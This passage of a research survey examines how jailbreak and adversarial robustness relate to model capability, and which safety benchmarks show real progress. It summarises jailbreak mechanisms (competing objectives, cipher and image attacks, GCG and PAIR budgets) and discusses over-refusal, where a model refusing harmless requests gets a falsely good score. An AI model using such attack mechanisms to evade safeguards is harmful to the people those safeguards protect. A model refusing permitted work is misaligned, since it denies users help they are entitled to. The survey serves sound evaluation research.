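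$$\text{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here ϵ is how far the average squared error on the training data falls below σ², and ≳ means the inequality holds up to constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about nd. With only about n, the function may be √d times less smooth than it could be.

The proof works by counting functions. A single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like about e^p separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p). The proof assumes parameters of limited size, some label noise and data that satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.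 High-dimensional normal distributions have this property.

Bubeck and Sellke used the law for what they call a highly speculative estimate that good robust ImageNet models would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. A network with about a billion has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. They set no threshold for a good model, so this result does not refute the estimate. The law also limits how smoothly a network can fit its training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images.

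Later work makes the size requirement less certain. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough for some data distributions, which removes the factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects smooth fitting to performance on new data under attack, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. For general data, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d). With 14 million images and 1,000 dimensions, that is about 1.02 if constants are ignored, so the bound barely constrains the model for large images.

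Together, the data and size theorems explain why scaling up can improve robust classifiers, but the conditions they give are necessary, not sufficient. A large network trained in the ordinary way on plenty of data meets both conditions and can still have zero robust accuracy. None of the three theorems covers a model that has to decide whether to refuse a request.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

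The main theory of why jailbreaks work consists of two hypotheses, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A jailbreak can make these goals conflict, so that a refusal would break an instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers much less than the vast range of text a model learns from. A model may understand and answer a request in an unusual format, although it never learned to refuse requests in that format.

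Wei and colleagues tested the hypotheses by using them to design attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, and recorded the outcome as unclear if a model did not understand the request. When they changed the part of an attack meant to create the conflict, the attack lost its effect, which is better evidence for the mechanism than a high success rate alone.

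Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not fix conflicting training goals or mismatched generalization. A larger model trained on the same conflicting goals still has the conflict. Scale could make mismatched generalization worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input and safety training may not cover the additional ones. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

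The results of Zhu and colleagues support one step of this argument. Stronger Claude models could read ciphers that weaker ones could not, so the range of inputs that safety training has to cover grows with capability. The experiment did not address whether the stronger models were also more willing to answer such inputs.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer support. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination. The evidence is still incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are not sufficiently understood.

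The hypotheses also allow a positive correlation. If developers widen safety training as fast as capability grows, larger models might learn the general idea of a harmful request better than smaller ones. The Qwen2.5 chat models fit this pattern, as do the models trained with human feedback that Ganguli and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues argued against relying on scale alone, which doesn't imply that more capable models must be less safe.

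### Pixels, text and models that take both

Attackers also have finer control over images than over text, because they can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word. If text attacks are weaker, chat models may look robust for reasons unrelated to their training, and correlations based on those attacks would be weak evidence of how robustness relates to capability.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found strong evidence that the text attacks of the time were too weak. The better of two attacks could change up to 30 tokens to get a model to produce toxic words. Its highest success rate was 84% on GPT-2 but only 8% on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. They then built test cases, using brute force to guarantee that a harmful input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it, so the low success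 rate on Vicuna does not prove that the model was robust.

Carlini and colleagues next attacked open models that accept images as well as text. By altering the image, they could easily get harmful output from models that normally behaved well. They conjectured that better text attacks would give the same control over text-only models. GCG, a text attack published later in 2023 by a team including Carlini and Nasr, partly confirmed this. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it got Vicuna 7B to answer without a refusal phrase on 90% of requests, though only 34% of requests drew a specific and convincing answer. These figures are only roughly comparable with those of the earlier experiment because the goals and set-ups differ.

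Adversarial training can remove much of the added vulnerability that comes with image inputs. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) describes language models that process images with large, adversarially trained encoders. The attack used PGD to alter an image so that harmful text became more likely, with a perturbation budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual 8/255. A model with the ordinary CLIP encoder was highly susceptible, but robust encoders significantly reduced the number of toxic outputs, to 137 with the larger encoder and 272 with the smaller one. Attacks aimed at threats and at people's identities still often worked.

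*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training first to an image-and-text model, trained from scratch on web-scale data, and then to a language model that uses it. Compared with the previous best models, robustness rose by about 20% on ImageNet, 30% on image captioning and 20% on questions about images. The new models also recognised objects and reasoned better than the baselines. Capability and robustness can therefore improve together in a system that produces language, at least when the attack comes through an image and the test mostly measures whether answers are correct.

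The text classifiers of Howe and colleagues faced attacks made of discrete tokens, but as in vision, each question had a right answer and the training targeted the attack. Adversarial training still made models of every size much more robust, so the pattern found in images also appeared in these classifiers. Using text instead of images seems to affect how easily an attacker finds a weakness more than it affects the relation between robustness and capability.

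### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Differences in training are the best-supported explanation for why the correlations differ. When researchers changed training while capability stayed nearly the same, robustness changed greatly in both vision and language models. Differences in training can also explain why the correlation changes sign within each field, which the difference between pixels and text can't explain because the medium stays the same within a field.

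Scoring is the second explanation for the difference. It certainly contributes for images, where it accounts for half the gain in one set of scaling runs. It probably has a large effect for language too, because AdvGLUE and HarmBench give contrasting results for the same chat models. There is less support for the narrower idea that competent answers lower the safety scores of capable models, since HarmBench's judge removes most of that effect, except for copyright and perhaps the weakest models.

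Mismatched generalization is a plausible third explanation. It offers a reason why capability alone does not bring jailbreak resistance, and the cipher results support its premise, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured its effect on a correlation across models. The theorems about data and size are more mathematically rigorous but explain less. They help account for the benefits of scale in robust vision models, under assumptions that real photographs may not meet.

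Noise and the difference between continuous and discrete inputs are the least supported explanations for the sign of the correlation. Both can distort a measured correlation, and weak text attacks can make a whole group of models look safer than they are. Running the same strong, adaptive attack on chat models that differ in size but share a safety-training method would separate these effects from the influence of training.

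## Which robustness measures show safety progress

General capability rises with almost every new generation of models, regardless of what safety researchers do. If a robustness score rises along with it, a developer can report a safer model without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues base their argument about research priorities on this problem.

### The argument from correlation

Computing power keeps growing, and AI methods that take advantage of the growth tend to overtake methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power. A safety problem that shrinks as models scale up will therefore probably keep shrinking without special effort. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that stay the same or get worse as models scale up.

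Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers choose benchmarks whose scores have a low correlation with capability, and that they invent methods that raise the correlation. These recommendations are compatible because the first is about which problem to pick and the second is about what solving it looks like. Ren and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which made larger models less toxic, something that had been difficult with earlier training. A researcher who picked toxicity because scale wasn't reducing it, and then found training that let scale reduce it, would have followed both recommendations. Once the correlation is high, researchers can work on other problems, so Ren and colleagues want them to recheck correlations whenever training methods change.

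Adversarial training in vision is a partial success. It makes robust accuracy rise with scale, but only for developers who keep using it, and it takes extra computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. A robustness score that correlates with capability can be expected to improve without special effort only if the training behind the correlation becomes standard.

### Objections to using the correlation

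A low correlation with capability can simply mean a bad test, because a benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention datasets too small to detect modest improvements. One remedy is to check whether different tests of the same property agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for refusal often agreed only weakly, and some pairs had correlations around zero or below. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so a low correlation with capability could come from the type of judge. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests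 are bad, because refusal may be several different properties.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compares a jailbreak test with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an AI agent completes. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, the paper found a correlation of +0.72 between the two safety scores across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but random noise in either test would not produce that agreement.

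The choice of models is a second weakness, which Ren and colleagues also concede. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between knowledge scores and jailbreak safety was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41, a difference that could be due to chance. In the same study, two safety scores seemed to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

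Ren and colleagues partly address this problem by analysing base models and chat models separately, but that may not be enough. Among developers with at least three models in the larger sample, developer identity accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak ranks that remained after adjusting for knowledge scores. A correlation within one developer's models would be more informative, but few developers have released enough models to calculate one.

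Correlations also reflect how past models were trained. More capable models are usually newer, so their developers have had longer to learn how to defend them. If companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, a safety score that now falls with capability could start to rise with it. Someone could also get the correlation they wanted by choosing which models to include. It is safer to treat the correlation as a forecast that assumes current training methods than as a fixed property of a benchmark. Still, some patterns do last, since Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024.

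A correlation also leaves out how far the score moves. In an ordinary linear regression, the slope is

$$\text{slope}=r\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{safety}}}{\sigma_{\text{capability}}}$$

where r is the (Pearson) correlation and each σ is a standard deviation across models. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 1 point on the other. A rise of one standard deviation in capability then brings 13.5 points on the first and 0.9 on the second. Only the first gives a company much to advertise. Ren and colleagues accordingly regard a benchmark as most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. Since they standardise capability, the slope adds only one fact to the correlation, the spread of the safety scores, and reporting that spread directly would be simpler.

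Finally, a safety problem can remain unsolved even when performance on it improves with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that safety work should continue in such cases. For example, robust ImageNet classifiers' clean and robust accuracy rise together, yet the best network still mislabels more than a quarter of images under attack. A high correlation is a reason to work on something else only if scaling will bring the score to an acceptable level before the failures do serious harm.

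### Calibration as a model for removing capability

Ren and colleagues' best example of a well-designed measure assesses calibration rather than robustness. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Two common measures of calibration correlate very differently with accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, language | Correlation with accuracy, vision |
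|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Root mean square (RMS) calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score for the chosen answers splits into two parts:

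$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\right]$$

The first part of the Brier score is calibration error, and its square root is the RMS measure. The second part shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Another model assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better, even though this model is overconfident and the first one isn't.

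The Brier score works well enough for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit it to that use. Early work on image corruption proposed measures that controlled for capability, and later papers drifted back to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues prefer measures designed to remove the effect of capability.

For image classifiers, the closest equivalent of dropping the second term is to use the survival rate, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This rate can still rise with capability, as it did in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues.

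The example also shows a risk of removing too much. The first model is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which of its answers to trust, because it assigns the same confidence to all of them.

### Wrongful refusals

Useless models can also get good robustness scores. A chat model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and a classifier that labels every picture "dog" keeps all of its correct answers under attack. The classifier's low clean accuracy reveals the problem, but a jailbreak test doesn't measure whether the chat model answers harmless requests.

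Wang and colleagues found a real benchmark with this flaw. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says which were unsafe. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

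When 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records instead would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

Jailbreak tests need the same correction, in this case a count of how many harmless requests the model refuses. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that refused more harmful requests to refuse more harmless ones too. Beyer and colleagues complain that many papers on defences report general capability benchmarks but no test of wrongful refusals. Such a test takes little compute, since it needs only one reply per request and no attack.

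Good test requests are harder to find. The best-known set, XSTest, uses harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops, but it is small. Some larger sets include requests that a developer might reasonably want refused, so refusing them is not clearly a mistake.

### Accuracy under natural and optimised attack

A gain on ImageNet-A or ANLI mostly shows that a model has become more capable, since scores on both correlate closely with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests may have measured something distinct from capability in the older models they were built to fool. Now a gain would be interesting only if the model beat others with the same accuracy on ordinary tests. A model cannot raise its score on either test by refusing needlessly, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

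Robust accuracy under a strong attack is better evidence of safety progress. Ordinary training leaves it near zero, so a high score shows that someone trained the classifier to resist attacks. Comparing two robust networks is harder, because clean accuracy and the training budget also affect the score. If a classifier can decline to answer, the tester also has to count how often it declines on unaltered images.

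Comparing models with the same clean accuracy removes much of this ambiguity. On ImageNet, ViT-g is 1.2 points more robust than ViT-H at the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference, though ViT-g's larger size might.

Bartoldson and colleagues provide a clearer case on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They used the same computation as the previous record holder to train a smaller network. Its robust accuracy was 0.90 points higher, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. Neither clean accuracy nor computation explains the gain, so the remaining explanations are the better balance between network size and data and any other design changes. The gain is small, but it is closer to differential safety progress than most of the larger gains on the leaderboard.

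### Fixed and renewable jailbreak sets

A fixed set of transferred jailbreaks has the advantage of testing every model on the same prompts. A higher score shows that a model resists more of those prompts, but the developer may have trained on them, or the model may differ from the ones used to build the attacks. A model that refused more requests of every kind would also score higher.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of requests, contain many near-duplicates and unrealistically blatant wording, which make models look safer than they are. Beyer and colleagues point out that the usual requests are short, single-turn and in English, and that papers often test on a subset of 40 to 160 requests without explaining how they chose it.

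The judge can be biased towards some models. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on almost 5.3 million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. A new defence can also change the style of a model's replies enough to cause errors in a judge that wasn't trained on such replies. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new method. They also acknowledge that small test sets make research affordable, and that a few dozen requests can be enough to show a defence's effect when it is large.

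Renewable test sets are meant to keep the prompts shared across models while replacing those that go stale. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran published attacks on four small open models and collected the resulting prompts. They then tested ten other models, some of them newer, larger or closed, on a selected subset. When a set goes stale, researchers can rerun the process with newer attacks and models. The table compares three ways of selecting prompts against HarmBench's own. Its last column gives the share of model pairs that the test can rank with some confidence because their 95% intervals do not overlap.

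| Prompt set | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, static | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| New prompts, chosen at random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| New prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| New prompts, best ones for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% |

The prompts with the highest success rate were the worst at separating models. A set of prompts that nearly always succeeds, or almost never does, leaves little room for models to differ. The third selection method looks like the better choice for measuring progress.

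Updating the prompts makes scores from different editions incomparable, so a developer can't show progress from one edition to the next without running the old model on the new prompts. The new prompts are also still transfer attacks, so a model can do well on them and still fail against someone who adapts to its replies.

### Adaptive attacks with a stated budget

A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed non-adaptive one, because the attacker had a chance to find this model's particular weaknesses. The result means little unless the attacker's budget is reported, since more attempts or more computation nearly always raise the success rate. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing methods. For example, a tester could report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or the computation needed to reach a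 50% success rate.

It is hard to compare attacks at equal budgets. With its default settings, GCG runs about 256,000 forward passes through the target model for one request. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, uses at most 60 replies from the target. But GCG often achieves most of its successes well before the default number of steps, so comparing the attacks at default settings makes it look less efficient than it is.

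Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a judge wrongly calls 2% of harmless replies harmful, and an attacker stops at the first reported success. After 25 attempts against a model that never does anything harmful, the chance of a false success is

$$1-0.98^{25}\approx 40\%$$

if the errors are independent. Someone has to read the reported successes, especially for strong models, where true successes are rare.

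The attack's goal can also distort robustness scores. Many automated attacks push the model to begin its response with one fixed phrase. A model that would naturally word its agreement differently is harder to push towards that phrase, so it appears more robust than it is. Training a defence against the same phrase similarly inflates its apparent robustness.

With these precautions, an improvement at a fixed budget shows that a model has become harder for that type of attacker to break. The tester still has to run the model on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also resist an adaptive attacker.

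### The Resilience Gap

Subtracting a model's performance without an attack is another way to isolate the effect of the attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use this approach in a test from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. They define the Resilience Gap as

$$\text{RG}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR is the share of replies that don't violate the benchmark's safety standard. A gap of 10 points means that jailbreaks made unsafe replies 10 points more common.

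Eight open-weight models received 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known single-turn jailbreaks. The results cover 11 of the 12 attacks because the judge could not handle the other one. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows some of the 11 types of harm.

| Type of request | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, with attack | Resilience Gap |
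|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The gap is largest where models were safest without an attack. Only three of the 192 replies about violent crime were unsafe without one, so nearly all of them could still become unsafe under a jailbreak. A small gap can therefore mean that a model was already unsafe before any attack. A model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, but so does one that refuses everything, so a report of the gap should include the rates with and without an attack.

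The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons. A model might fail to understand the rewritten request, or the judge might fail to understand the reply. A model might also recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of content. Refusing based on style would protect against these attacks, but it could also block harmless requests written in the same style. To detect this, the benchmark would need to include harmless requests rewritten with the same jailbreaks.

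The judge is the weakest part of the measurement. On 859 human-labelled replies, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of all replies, but in the main test it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower there, perhaps because more of the replies were plain refusals, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the results. The 7.57-point gap could change considerably if the judge errs more often on replies to attacks than on other replies.

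MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, but lets approved reviewers inspect them. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence of progress. A smaller gap in a later edition would be evidence of progress if that edition reruns some of the same models and neither the baseline rate nor the rate of wrongful refusals rises.

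### Effort to break a system and harm afterwards

The time or money needed to break a system is the easiest measure to interpret. It covers filters and monitoring as well as the model, and the score does not directly include the model's capability. When the time an expert needs for an attack rises from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, as AISI found for biological misuse, the product has become harder to abuse in that area.

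The time experts need to jailbreak a system depends on their tools, which improve every year. A system tested in 2026 faces stronger methods than one tested in 2024, so if both took equally long to break, the newer one would be better defended. Retesting the old system with the new tools would make the two times comparable. Wrongful refusals matter too, because a filter that blocked every question about biology would take experts a very long time to get past.

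None of the measures so far covers how much damage a successful attack does. Safety benchmarks assess the potential to cause harm, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), so a newer model can score worse than an older one because it can help with harmful tasks the older one could not do. The MLCommons judge partly measures this on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 means the reply gives no help, 1 means it gives common knowledge, and 2 means it gives specific, usable help.

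Total risk can increase even when a falling attack success rate reflects real differential safety progress. For example, if attacks succeed half as often but each success does three times as much harm, the expected harm per attempt rises by 50%.

Harm is also the measure on which greater capability is most strongly linked to worse safety scores. Ren and colleagues report results for WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Correct answers lower the safety score, and its correlations with capability are −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0% in the three areas. If a more capable model gave attackers less useful help, its greater capability would therefore be an unlikely explanation. The tester would still need to ask ordinary questions in the same subjects to see whether the model had lost the knowledge that students and doctors need.

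### Comparing a model before and after a defence

The most direct way to control for capability is to compare the same model with and without the defence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark score | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Attack failure rate after 100 adaptive attempts | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 6% | 38% |

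The tester has to rerun the attack against each version, since reusing prompts that worked on the undefended model would make both defences look better than they are. With 400 harmful requests, the 35-point gain from defence A has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 400 harmless requests, the 2-point rise in wrongful refusals has a margin of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. Defence A therefore improves safety with almost no measured rise in wrongful refusals.

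Defence B has the best robustness score, but it also refuses 38% of harmless requests. To tell whether it is better than A, we would have to compare them at the same refusal rate, for instance by making A stricter until it also refused 38%. This is like comparing vision models at the same clean accuracy. If A then stopped 95% of attacks, B's higher score would have come only from refusing more requests.

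### Reading the residual across models

Outsiders often can't get a version of a commercial model without its defences. They can still ask whether it is safer than its capability predicts. The procedure is to fit a line through older models, use it to predict the new model's score and subtract the prediction. What remains is the residual. In this invented example the line is

$$\text{predicted attack failure rate}=50+4.3\times\text{capabilities score}$$

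| Model | Capabilities score | Attack failure rate | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older 1 | −2 | 42% | 41.4% | +0.6 |
| Older 2 | −1 | 44% | 45.7% | −1.7 |
| Older 3 | 0 | 52% | 50.0% | +2.0 |
| Older 4 | 1 | 53% | 54.3% | −1.3 |
| Older 5 | 2 | 59% | 58.6% | +0.4 |
| New P | 2 | 60% | 58.6% | +1.4 |
| New Q | 0 | 58% | 50.0% | +8.0 |

New P has the highest robustness of all seven models, but its score is close to what its capability predicts. New Q has a lower score and a much larger residual. With only five older models, the 95% margin for a new prediction is about 7 points for P and 6 for Q, so only Q's residual exceeds its margin. The tester would then repeat the analysis with wrongful refusals, to check that Q had not simply started refusing more requests overall.

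Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version of this method to get a correlation of +0.72. They measured capability with only two knowledge tests, so their residuals may still reflect other abilities, such as planning. Desai and colleagues suggest instead removing the first principal component of all the benchmarks, which would capture more abilities.

Regression can also remove too much. If robustness depends on both capability and safety training, as in the earlier model R = βK + γT, a regression on capability alone gives a slope of

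$$\beta+\gamma\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between capability and safety training. With β at 0.3, γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.6, the slope is 0.84, and almost two thirds of it is really the effect of safety training. The regression then treats most of the safety work at the leading companies as if capability had produced it, and the residuals understate their progress. Companies could settle the question by giving testers such as AISI a version of each model from before its safety training, which would make the direct comparison possible.
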